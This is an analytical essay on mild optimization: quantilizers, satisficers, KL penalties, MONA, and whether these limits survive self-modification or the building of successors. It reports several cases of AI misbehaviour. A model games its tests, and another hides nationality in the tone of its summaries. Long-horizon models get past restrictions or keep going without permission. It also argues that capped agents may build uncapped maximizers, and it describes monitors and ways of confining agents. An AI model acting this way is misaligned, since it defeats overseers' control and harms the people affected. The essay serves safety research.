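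The laboratory can do better if it can check a proposal without carrying it out. A computer can check a mathematical proof without harming anyone, so discarding 999,999 bad proofs only uses some electricity. But a treatment that passes a check may still have side effects that the check doesn't measure.

A quantilizer can't find a solution that its base distribution never contains, because zero divided by q is still zero. If no clerk has ever sent patients to the second clinic, a quantilizer that samples from the clerks' timetables won't either. Unlike the clerks, a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so how much a limit hurts its performance depends on how rare the good answers are. The training of reasoning models offers some evidence about this.

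### Reasoning models without the penalty

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, where a program can check the result. Some of these training recipes omit the KL penalty.

In an influential example, *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped the penalty and trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems, giving 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They wrote that the penalty was unnecessary because a model that is learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. That explains why a penalty might hinder training, but it doesn't show that moving far is safe.

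The way they score answers provides a better reason. The penalty guards against errors in a reward model, and DAPO doesn't use a reward model because such models are prone to exploitation. It compares the final answer with the correct one, which leaves much less room for exploitation but still rewards a correct answer whatever the reasoning behind it.

It is hard to tell from the results how much the penalty lowered scores. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the standard method scored 30% and the full recipe scored 50%. The researchers measured the score after adding each of five changes, but removing the penalty was not one of them.

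DAPO does keep another limit. Within each round of training, it stops pushing a token's probability up once that probability has grown by 28%. The usual figure is 20%, and the researchers raised it so that rare tokens could become more likely faster. This limits how much the model changes in each round but not in total, since nineteen rounds at the maximum would make a token more than 100 times as likely.

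Later recipes differ on whether to keep the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write even longer answers, omits it, as DAPO does. Others keep the penalty but change the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated with newer work, explains that the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference eventually outweighs the reward, so training stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) therefore occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports resetting the reference, after one long run suddenly got worse at competitive programming and others stopped improving while their divergence jumped.

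These resets help training, but they weaken the penalty as a safeguard. Each new reference has already drifted from the original, so the permitted departures add up, much as they do when a scheduler quantilizes each week separately.

The survey finds that most papers still include a KL penalty. One reason, given in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that without the penalty the training objective makes no reference to the original model. The model can then lose abilities that the reward doesn't test. This evidence covers only published recipes. As the DAPO researchers complain, the developers of leading reasoning models conceal important details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how many have kept the penalty.

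### Can training go beyond the base model?

Dropping the penalty lets a model move further from its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, but it may not let the model solve problems that the base model couldn't already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

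With a single attempt, the trained models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Models trained with DAPO and another recipe were nearly 30% ahead with one attempt, but their base models also overtook them with enough attempts.

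Training can raise a model's average success rate per attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average rises from 5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

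A model given enough attempts at a maths problem may guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues checked the model's reasoning on the hardest questions. On a benchmark of school problems, the base model got 25 of the hardest ones right, and 24 of those had at least one correct line of reasoning. They conclude that current training mostly makes a model quicker to find answers it could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, did add new reasoning patterns.

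If these findings are right, a limit reduces capability less than it appears to. Picking the best of 256 answers keeps a model within about 4.5 nats of its base model, and on these benchmarks it would solve at least as many problems as a model trained with reinforcement learning. This requires extra computation and a checker that can recognize a correct answer. Benchmarks come with such a checker, but the hospital has no program that can recognize a good timetable.

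Other researchers dispute the ceiling or its cause. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) attributes it to the usual KL penalty, which strongly discourages a model from writing anything that the reference model almost never writes. The paper proposes a penalty that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which leaves the model freer to move towards rare text with a high reward. But the usual penalty can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained with DAPO had no KL penalty and still fell behind its base model.

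*ProRL* argues that most studies stop training too early, and that longer training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 1,024 attempts will find a solution only about 1% of the time. Training that makes the solution routine could be described as creating an ability or as amplifying one. Under either description, a quantilizer needs a q of around 1/100,000 to find such a solution reliably, which raises the bound on hidden cost by a factor of 100,000.

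### Giving up long plans

Developers can also limit how far ahead training optimizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a system can learn an odd first step because of what it makes possible ten steps later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes this delayed credit. An overseer scores each action partly on its immediate result and partly on how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and training maximizes this score one step at a time. The overseer must not base the score on what actually happens afterwards, because training would then reward long plans again.

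Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. The model trained with MONA scored lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, which made its decisions more accurate than they could have been without that information. The MONA model's decisions were about as accurate as possible without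 knowing nationality. In both tasks, the reward lost under MONA was reward the developers would not have wanted.

In the third task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. If it blocked a camera first, it could push in a second box and score twice. When the overseer's judgements were accurate, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended. As the researchers added noise to those judgements, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but if it looked too far ahead, it blocked the camera. A limit on planning therefore reduces performance more when the overseer is less able to judge which steps are useful.

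The biggest loss would be good plans that no overseer understands. In a match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn that move, because an overseer would have had no reason to approve it. The score in Go is exactly right, so the move's strangeness did no harm. When the score is imperfect, a strange plan could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

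Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary training, and they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose failures developers could still detect and patch. The language models in their experiments took only two steps, so the results don't show how much worse MONA would do on long, useful tasks.

### Persistence is what developers sell

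Long tasks have since become an important selling point. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work on its own for very long periods, and which disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. In one test, at a step where earlier models had given up, it spent about an hour getting past a restriction to publish a result that it should have shared only inside the company.

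According to OpenAI, the model's persistence makes it useful but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can stop it. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

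OpenAI lost some weeks of use to these measures, which also caused some unnecessary interruptions, but it was not trying to make the model give up sooner. It made the first version of the safeguards conservative and says it has been adjusting them to interrupt less without weakening them. OpenAI will sometimes accept a greater loss than this, since it later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept going without permission.

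Developers will be tempted to loosen a limit when they can see the benefit but not the harm. Moving a quantilizer from the top 1% to the top 0.5% raises its average score by about 8%, which developers will see in their next results. It also doubles the bound on hidden harm, which by definition the score doesn't measure. No single halving looks reckless, but ten would raise the average score by about two-thirds and multiply the bound on hidden harm by about a thousand.

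Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies sell schedulers, and hospitals buy whichever has the better records. If both companies quantilize the top 1%, they share the market. Either can take the other's customers by moving to the top 0.1%, so the other has to follow. They then share the market again, but their records are about a quarter better and the bound on hidden harm is ten times as high. Patients bear the harm, and a company that went back to 1% alone would lose its customers.

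### Slowing the builders

In 2026, AI companies publicly debated a slowdown, which would delay when developers build or use stronger agents. A cap instead limits each choice an agent makes. The hospital could buy a stronger scheduler every month and hold each one to the top 1%, or keep one scheduler for ten years and let it search without a cap. But a company that slows down alone has the same problem as one that caps its agents alone, so the debate gives some idea of what companies will give up.

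In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone loses its position while its rivals' systems remain as dangerous as before. The drawback is that the commitment lapses when the race is close, which is when a company has most reason to skimp on safety.

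In June Anthropic called for companies to pause together. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that competitors would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped, agreement on what was too fast, and someone with the authority to call a halt, none of which existed.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more gradual plan, which would slow AI development without halting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities were advancing faster than safety work, partly because AI had begun to help build its successors, and that commercial incentives could add to the danger. Under the plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek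 a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second may need exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between rivals, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call, and Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. The governments that would have to enforce it were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the race but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares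 to the public. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause infeasible and undesirable and proposed five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, as an experiment, and had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January.

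Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compared the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His illustration assumes six more generations of Claude once AI systems start improving themselves, so 14 days for each would add at most 84 days. The waits proposed for the law would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei's first essay said could greatly reduce the risk. The gap is a fair measure of how much less Anthropic will do alone than it would accept if the law bound everyone.

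It is unclear whether even the smaller measures hurt developers much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the training run's original date or its new one. It accepts that there was probably some delay, because the company had already reported one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But it kept releasing products throughout, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though an index change that day may explain part of the rise.

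None of the five principles would cap how hard a deployed agent pursues its task. Embedded evaluators could help enforce such a cap if competitors ever agreed on one. A quantilizer's q is a number in a program that an evaluator can read, so each company could confirm that the others were keeping to it. A trained tendency to stop at "good enough" isn't written down anywhere, so evaluators would have to rely on tests that have gaps. In either case they would need to see how the system works. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

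## Do the limits survive self-modification and delegation to successors?

An evaluator who reads q in the scheduler's program learns only about that program. If the hospital lets the scheduler edit its own code or commission other software, the scheduler could respect its cap in every choice it makes and still start a successor that has no cap. A successor is a modified version of the original system, or another system that the original builds, trains or delegates to.

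This can happen in three ways:

- The scheduler rewrites itself, for example by deleting the step that draws at random from the best timetables.
- It builds another system or delegates to one, for example by telling a booking agent to find free slots.
- Its developers use it to train the next model, for example by having it write practice timetables or mark the new model's attempts.

When the scheduler rewrites itself or delegates, it picks its own successor, so whether its limits survive depends on how it decides. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between rewriting and delegating, because an agent that is part of the world it acts on has to treat its future self as one more thing its actions affect. In practice, delegation may be harder to notice, because the original program still looks the same. When developers train the next model, people make the choice, and the limits' survival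 depends on how much of the old system's mildness the new one acquires.

### What makes a way of deciding last

An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its way of making decisions. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with reflective consistency, which requires only that an agent approve of its current method, though it may approve of others just as much. Researchers also say that a method "tiles" if each agent passes it on to its successor.

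A system's goal may outlast the limit on how the system pursues it. Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems of almost any design will protect their goals from modification and try to act more like rational maximizers, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. If he is right, a scheduler with a near-miss goal would keep the goal and drop the cap. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) warn in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a highly intelligent system may instead swap its goal for one that is easier to achieve. The hospital could then learn little about the new goal from its evidence about the old one.

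An agent that cares about keeping its limit also needs a way to judge successors more capable than itself, even though it can't predict everything they will do. Similarly, someone driving to a new city plans the route but not every step, and trusts their future self with the details. That kind of trust is surprisingly hard to justify formally.

An agent might trust its successor because the successor acts only on what it can prove, and whatever it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can already prove P. An agent that accepted this principle for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that trusts its successors for no reason can instead put a job off forever. For example, this week's scheduler might leave the backlog to next week's version, which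 leaves it to the version after that, with each expecting a later one to clear it.

The formal results Demski and Garrabrant describe cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. These results help explain how a satisficer could trust another satisficer, but not why it would turn down a maximizer.

### Why a satisficer may accept a maximizer

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) sets out the basic argument. Let U be the quantity that an agent wants enough of. Then

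expected U with a maximizer of U ≥ expected U with a satisficer of U

A maximizer can always make the choices a satisficer would have made, and it departs from them only to get more U. So whenever a satisficer has an acceptable plan, becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer work out the plan is also acceptable, unless others punish agents for being maximizers. It may also be less work, since drawing up a year of timetables with waits under 45 days takes a lot of calculation, while changing "pick any acceptable timetable" to "pick the best one" might take a single line of code.

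A commenter on the post describes a case in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The agent needs an expected nine paperclips and is about to play a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer, it would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximizer, it would choose ten, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

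A satisficer that chose its whole strategy before the toss could plan to refuse the nine without modifying itself. It would then play this game exactly as a maximizer would. In games with several acceptable strategies, it could still choose among them as before.

The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for most situations. If the scheduler can already keep waits under 45 days, becoming a maximizer is one more acceptable plan, and whether it does so depends on how it breaks ties. If five of its 20 acceptable plans hand the work to a maximizer and it picks at random, it will choose one of those five a quarter of the time. If it picks the plan that takes the least effort, it might choose one of them every time.

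The result also depends on whether the cap applies to the expected number of paperclips or to the value of each outcome. An agent that needs an expected nine paperclips will accept a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of winning 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the average is ten. An agent that puts no value on paperclips beyond the ninth will refuse the gamble, but it already maximizes a capped quantity, so it has the same reason as the scheduler with a capped score to keep making success a little more certain.

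Forbidding self-modification would not be enough, because a satisficer can build a maximizer instead. The scheduler might tell a booking agent to find as many free slots as possible. Once waits fall below 45 days, the scheduler stops, but the booking agent carries on. The extra optimization can also come from the system's own calculations. *Mild optimization* points out that at many steps, taking the highest-ranked answer is as easy as taking a random good one. A limit on effort doesn't help either, because the easiest way to get the job done may be to build another system without that limit. The entry concludes that the work of such helpers should count towards the original system's limit.

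Some agents have a reason to avoid becoming maximizers. *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes agents that maximize f(E[U]), where f rises in some places and falls in others. The aspiration-based scheduler with a target of 30 extra appointments is similar, since it counts an expected 60 as a miss. But f depends only on the expected value. If a maximizing successor would add 60 appointments and doing nothing would add none, the scheduler could toss a coin to choose between them, which gives an expected value of exactly 30. It would then create a maximizer half the time, unless another rule prevented it.

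### The dispute over quantilizers

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilization tiles, because a quantilizer "has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the clerks' plans commissions a new scheduler with a cap, and another one in 1,000 commissions one without. The ranking gives no credit for a cap, and the uncapped scheduler would produce shorter recorded waits, so it ranks first. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 is then certain to choose it.

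*Mild optimization* is more hopeful. It agrees that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer, but argues that a quantilizer is less likely to do so because it narrows down the future only to a certain extent and never aims at a single outcome. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer would commission the uncapped scheduler 10% of the time, whereas a satisficer might do so every time. The two positions are compatible because a quantilizer can lack any preference for quantilizer successors and still be limited in how strongly it favours other kinds.

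A stronger defence is that Taylor's bound already covers dangerous successors, because the cost of an option includes everything that follows from it, including whatever a successor does. If commissioning an uncapped scheduler leads to disaster, then either the clerks almost never do it or their expected cost was never low. This reasoning holds for a single choice of policy, even if the system reveals that policy one action at a time, as long as it draws each action with the probability that the original choice implies.

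How much protection this gives depends on how often the base distribution starts new systems. The table shows the highest probability the bound allows for a single action.

| How often the base distribution starts a training run | Limit with q = 0.1 | Limit with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in a million actions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Once in 1,000 actions | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Once in 20 actions | 1 in 2 | None |

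One in ten is a high probability for something that might need to happen only once. If the scheduler quantilizes each action separately and reaches that limit every time, there is a 65% chance that it starts a training run within ten actions. For the clerks, the chance is about 1%. Choosing all ten actions as a single plan doesn't help, because about 1% of the clerks' ten-action plans include a training run, and those plans could make up almost all of the top 1%.

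We should expect close to the worst case if the runs work well. A capable new optimizer helps with almost any goal, so plans that create one will tend to rank near the top whichever near-miss goal is used to rank them. In most other cases, harmful options rank near the top only under scores that happen to favour them.

The defence also depends on an option doing the same harm whoever chooses it. A clerk who commissions a booking tool tells it what to do and notices if it goes wrong. The scheduler may instead pass its own near-miss goal on to the tool, perhaps with nobody watching. The tool would then do more harm than the clerks' record suggests, even if the program and the purchase order were identical.

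### How much selection reaches a dangerous plan?

A more radical objection is that quantilizing is no safer than letting an optimizer send a very short message. An optimizer that must describe its strategy in n bits performs as well as a quantilizer whose q is 2⁻ⁿ, apart from a fixed number of extra bits. If n is 20, q is about one in a million.

The argument has two halves. First, suppose the base distribution consists of random instructions, so any strategy with an n-bit description turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws. The best of these strategies is then common enough that a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must do at least as well. Second, suppose the optimizer has a fixed recipe for generating a sequence of random strategies and can refer to each by its position. About one in 2ⁿ is good enough for the quantilizer, so one will almost certainly appear within the first few times 2ⁿ strategies,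 and its position takes only about n bits to write down.

This matters for successors because "search for the best plan and carry it out" is a short instruction, as Cohen and colleagues noted about reward-seeking policies. If q is small enough for a quantilizer to find useful strategies among random instructions, the quantilizer may also find that instruction.

But few people would choose random instructions as a base distribution. Nearly all random commands to a coffee-making robot would only make it twitch, so q would have to be tiny before the robot made any coffee. Suppose instead that the base distribution is people's attempts to steer the robot with a joystick, and that half of these succeed. A quantilizer that draws from the top quarter of the attempts will do better than the people do, and needs only log₂ 4 = 2 bits of selection. Two bits aren't enough to describe an optimizer, so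 the quantilizer can reliably select one only if people already start one in at least a quarter of their attempts.

An option with base probability p requires log₂(1/p) bits of selection to become certain, and a quantilizer supplies log₂(1/q). If the clerks start a training run once in 1,000 actions, making it certain takes about 10 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 supplies 6.6, and the shortfall of 3.3 bits limits the probability to one in ten. The short-message argument is therefore an objection to quantilizers with random base distributions, but a much weaker one to those that imitate people who rarely build other systems.

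### Giving an agent a reason to keep the draw

Even if dangerous successors are rare, an agent that can edit its own code may have a reason to remove the random draw. If it judges its options by their average score, drawing from ten timetables is worse than always using the best one, unless all ten tie. In the bell-curve example, the top ten of 1,000 timetables had an average recorded saving of 11.9 days, and the best had about 14.5. An agent that judged timetables only by recorded savings would therefore gain about 2.6 days by deleting the draw.

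An infrafunction changes what the agent cares about so that it prefers the draw. Instead of a single value function, the agent has a set of them, and it judges a strategy by its expected value under the worst function in the set. To get a quantilizer, let the set contain every value function V whose average distance from the score U, under the base distribution B, is at most ε. The guaranteed value of a strategy P is then

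E_P[U] − ε × (the largest ratio of P to B)

This is Carey's guarantee for a score that misses only harms, but here it describes the agent's own preferences. Let ε be 0.05 days. An agent that always uses the best timetable chooses it 1,000 times as often as the clerks would, so the guarantee is 14.5 − 50 = −35.5 days. Drawing from the top 1% guarantees 11.9 − 5 = 6.9 days, and drawing from the top 3% guarantees about 8.5. Deleting the draw would therefore leave this agent worse off, however intelligent it became.

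Other assumptions about the error lead to other strategies. If the agent assumes a limit on the root-mean-square error instead of the average error, it weights each timetable by how far its score exceeds some threshold. A timetable that beats the threshold by three times as much as another becomes three times as likely, relative to how likely the clerks were to produce it. The penalty then grows with the χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in their experiments. If the agent assumes that no error anywhere exceeds a fixed size, it picks the highest-scoring option. A designer can choose one of these assumptions or something in between.

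The agent also has to remain stable as it learns. If it updates its set of value functions by a particular rule after each observation, it provably does at least as well, by its original standard, as it would by switching to any other goal. But the update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently, which is awkward because the agent has to keep track of those alternatives to judge its current plans. Suppose one value function counts only the northern patients and another only the southern ones, and the city is about to open a clinic in one of the two districts. If the agent would have favoured the south had the clinic opened there, it can favour the north when the clinic opens in the north.

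Infrafunctions clearly answer the claim that random behaviour can never be stable, but they don't show that the average error, ε, is small. Successors make it much harder to keep ε small, because it may be enormous if the base distribution contains even a few plans that build an unsafe optimizer. A simple description of sensible plans may not separate those that build optimizers from those that don't. One proposal is to draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and policies, and have the agent assume the worst beyond them. The agent would then rate any plan to build an unfamiliar system as bad, without anyone having to predict what that system would do.

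This caution about unfamiliar outcomes can also give an agent a reason to prevent them when people cause them. It might obstruct staff who wanted to reorganize the hospital, for example. If its caution applies only to its own policies, it has less reason to interfere, but it may then overlook what its successors do.

Designers have to write an infrafunction into the agent, as they do with a quantilizer's rule. Training a network to draw at random would not give it a reason to keep doing so.

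### Quantilizing the choice of successors

Developers could accept that systems will produce successors and use quantilization to choose them. In Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the options are question-answering systems, each of which can do three jobs. It can answer ordinary questions, propose a score for judging other systems, and propose a trusted distribution from which to pick them. The process runs as follows:

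1. People supply the first trusted distribution and the first score.
2. A quantilizer uses them to produce a new distribution over question-answering systems.
3. The process draws two systems independently and asks one for a score and the other for a trusted distribution.
4. The quantilizer runs again with these, and the process continues until another round changes nothing.

No system judges itself, and people can criticize a system's reasoning as well as its answers. The scheme is meant to explain where a trusted distribution comes from, which ordinary quantilization leaves open.

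One of Demski's two objections to his own design is that risk can grow with every round. Suppose one in a million of the original systems is catastrophic and q is 0.01. If each round's output became the next round's base distribution, the bound on the risk would rise to one in 10,000 after the first round, one in 100 after the second and 1 after the third. The process might avoid this growth if each generation also got much better at recognizing dangerous systems. For example, if the risk started at one in 10,000 and fell tenfold each round, the total across all rounds would never exceed one in 9,000. Demski doesn't see how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

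Demski's second objection is that an unlucky random draw could produce a poor score, which would select a poor system, which would propose another poor score, with no guarantee that a later round would correct the drift. A good system may also be harder to find than a catastrophic one. If one in 10,000 candidates has the right values and one in 1,000 has wrong but coherent ones, a q small enough to single out the first group bounds the probability of drawing from the second only at 10, which rules nothing out. He says these problems have made him suspect that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

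### When building successors is ordinary work

Few hospital clerks have trained a model, but AI researchers do it routinely, and AI systems now help them. The base distribution for an agent that does research therefore contains many training runs and many instructions to other agents.

Suppose human researchers start a training run in one of every 20 tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then start one in every task without breaking the bound. The company wants training runs, so the extra ones may matter only when they do harm. If one run in 10,000 does serious harm, the base distribution causes such harm once in 200,000 tasks, and the quantilizer at most once in 2,000. At 10,000 tasks a day, the bound allows up to five serious harms a day on average. The company would also have estimated the rate of harm from runs that people designed and supervised, rather than from runs the quantilizer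 started.

Developers can also pass on a system's habits without the system choosing anything. The company that sells the scheduler might start the new model from a copy of the old one, train it on timetables the old one produced, or use the old one to grade the new one's timetables.

A copy starts with whatever mildness the old model had, but further training can remove it, particularly if that training rewards persistence. Training on the old model's timetables teaches the new one to produce similar timetables in similar situations, but not necessarily the rule behind them. If the company keeps only the best timetables in each generation, it also repeats the loop in Demski's first objection, and the bound gets worse each time.

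Having the old scheduler mark the new model's work is the least reliable way to pass on mildness. The old scheduler may search gently when it draws up a timetable, but that doesn't limit how strongly training optimizes the new model against its marks. If training pushes hard for high marks, the new model will learn to exploit the old scheduler's marking errors. The company would need to limit the new training run as well, for example by stopping early.

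Distillation can pass on more than the ways of reasoning that Yue and colleagues studied. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can pass through seemingly unrelated data. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The trait generally failed to pass between models that started from different base models.

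If a near-miss goal can be transmitted in the same way, the company could check every practice timetable, find nothing wrong and still pass the goal on. Mildness might be transmitted too, which would help. But unlike a favourite animal, which shows up in a one-word answer, mildness depends on when a system stops during a long task. The models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested could behave well for 40 steps before they began to overshoot.

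No published experiment appears to test whether the successors of a mild system are mild. *Mild optimization* suggests that problems of this kind are hard to exhibit in current machine learning, but this looks less true now that models help build other models. Researchers could train a model to stop once it reaches a set target, have it write training data for a new model, and then test the new model on longer tasks with several targets at once. They could repeat this over several generations to see whether mildness fades. They could also let a mild agent choose between a capped helper and an uncapped one, and count how often it picks each.

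The closest evidence so far is the decline in restraint from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra. We don't know what caused it, so we can't say whether the restraint failed to carry over or later training weakened it.

### Keeping the limit outside the system

Armstrong thinks that only very well-written rules could stop a satisficer from turning itself into a maximizer, because there are so many ways to do it. A rule against "building an optimizer" would have to cover a booking agent, a changed line of code and perhaps a spreadsheet that sorts timetables by score.

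The hospital can avoid defining an optimizer if the scheduler only ranks the clerks' timetables and a separate program makes the random draw. Even if the scheduler rewrites itself or consults a much stronger system, it can change only the ranking, so the bound also holds for the successor.

The arrangement fails if a successor can act in any other way, for example by editing the drawing program or sending instructions to the clinics. The hospital can block these routes by allowing the scheduler only to return a ranked list. A research agent is harder to confine because it needs to run code and start other agents to do its job. Its developers could require a person to approve each new agent, but if it started 500 a day and each review took five minutes, one day's agents would take more than 41 hours to review.
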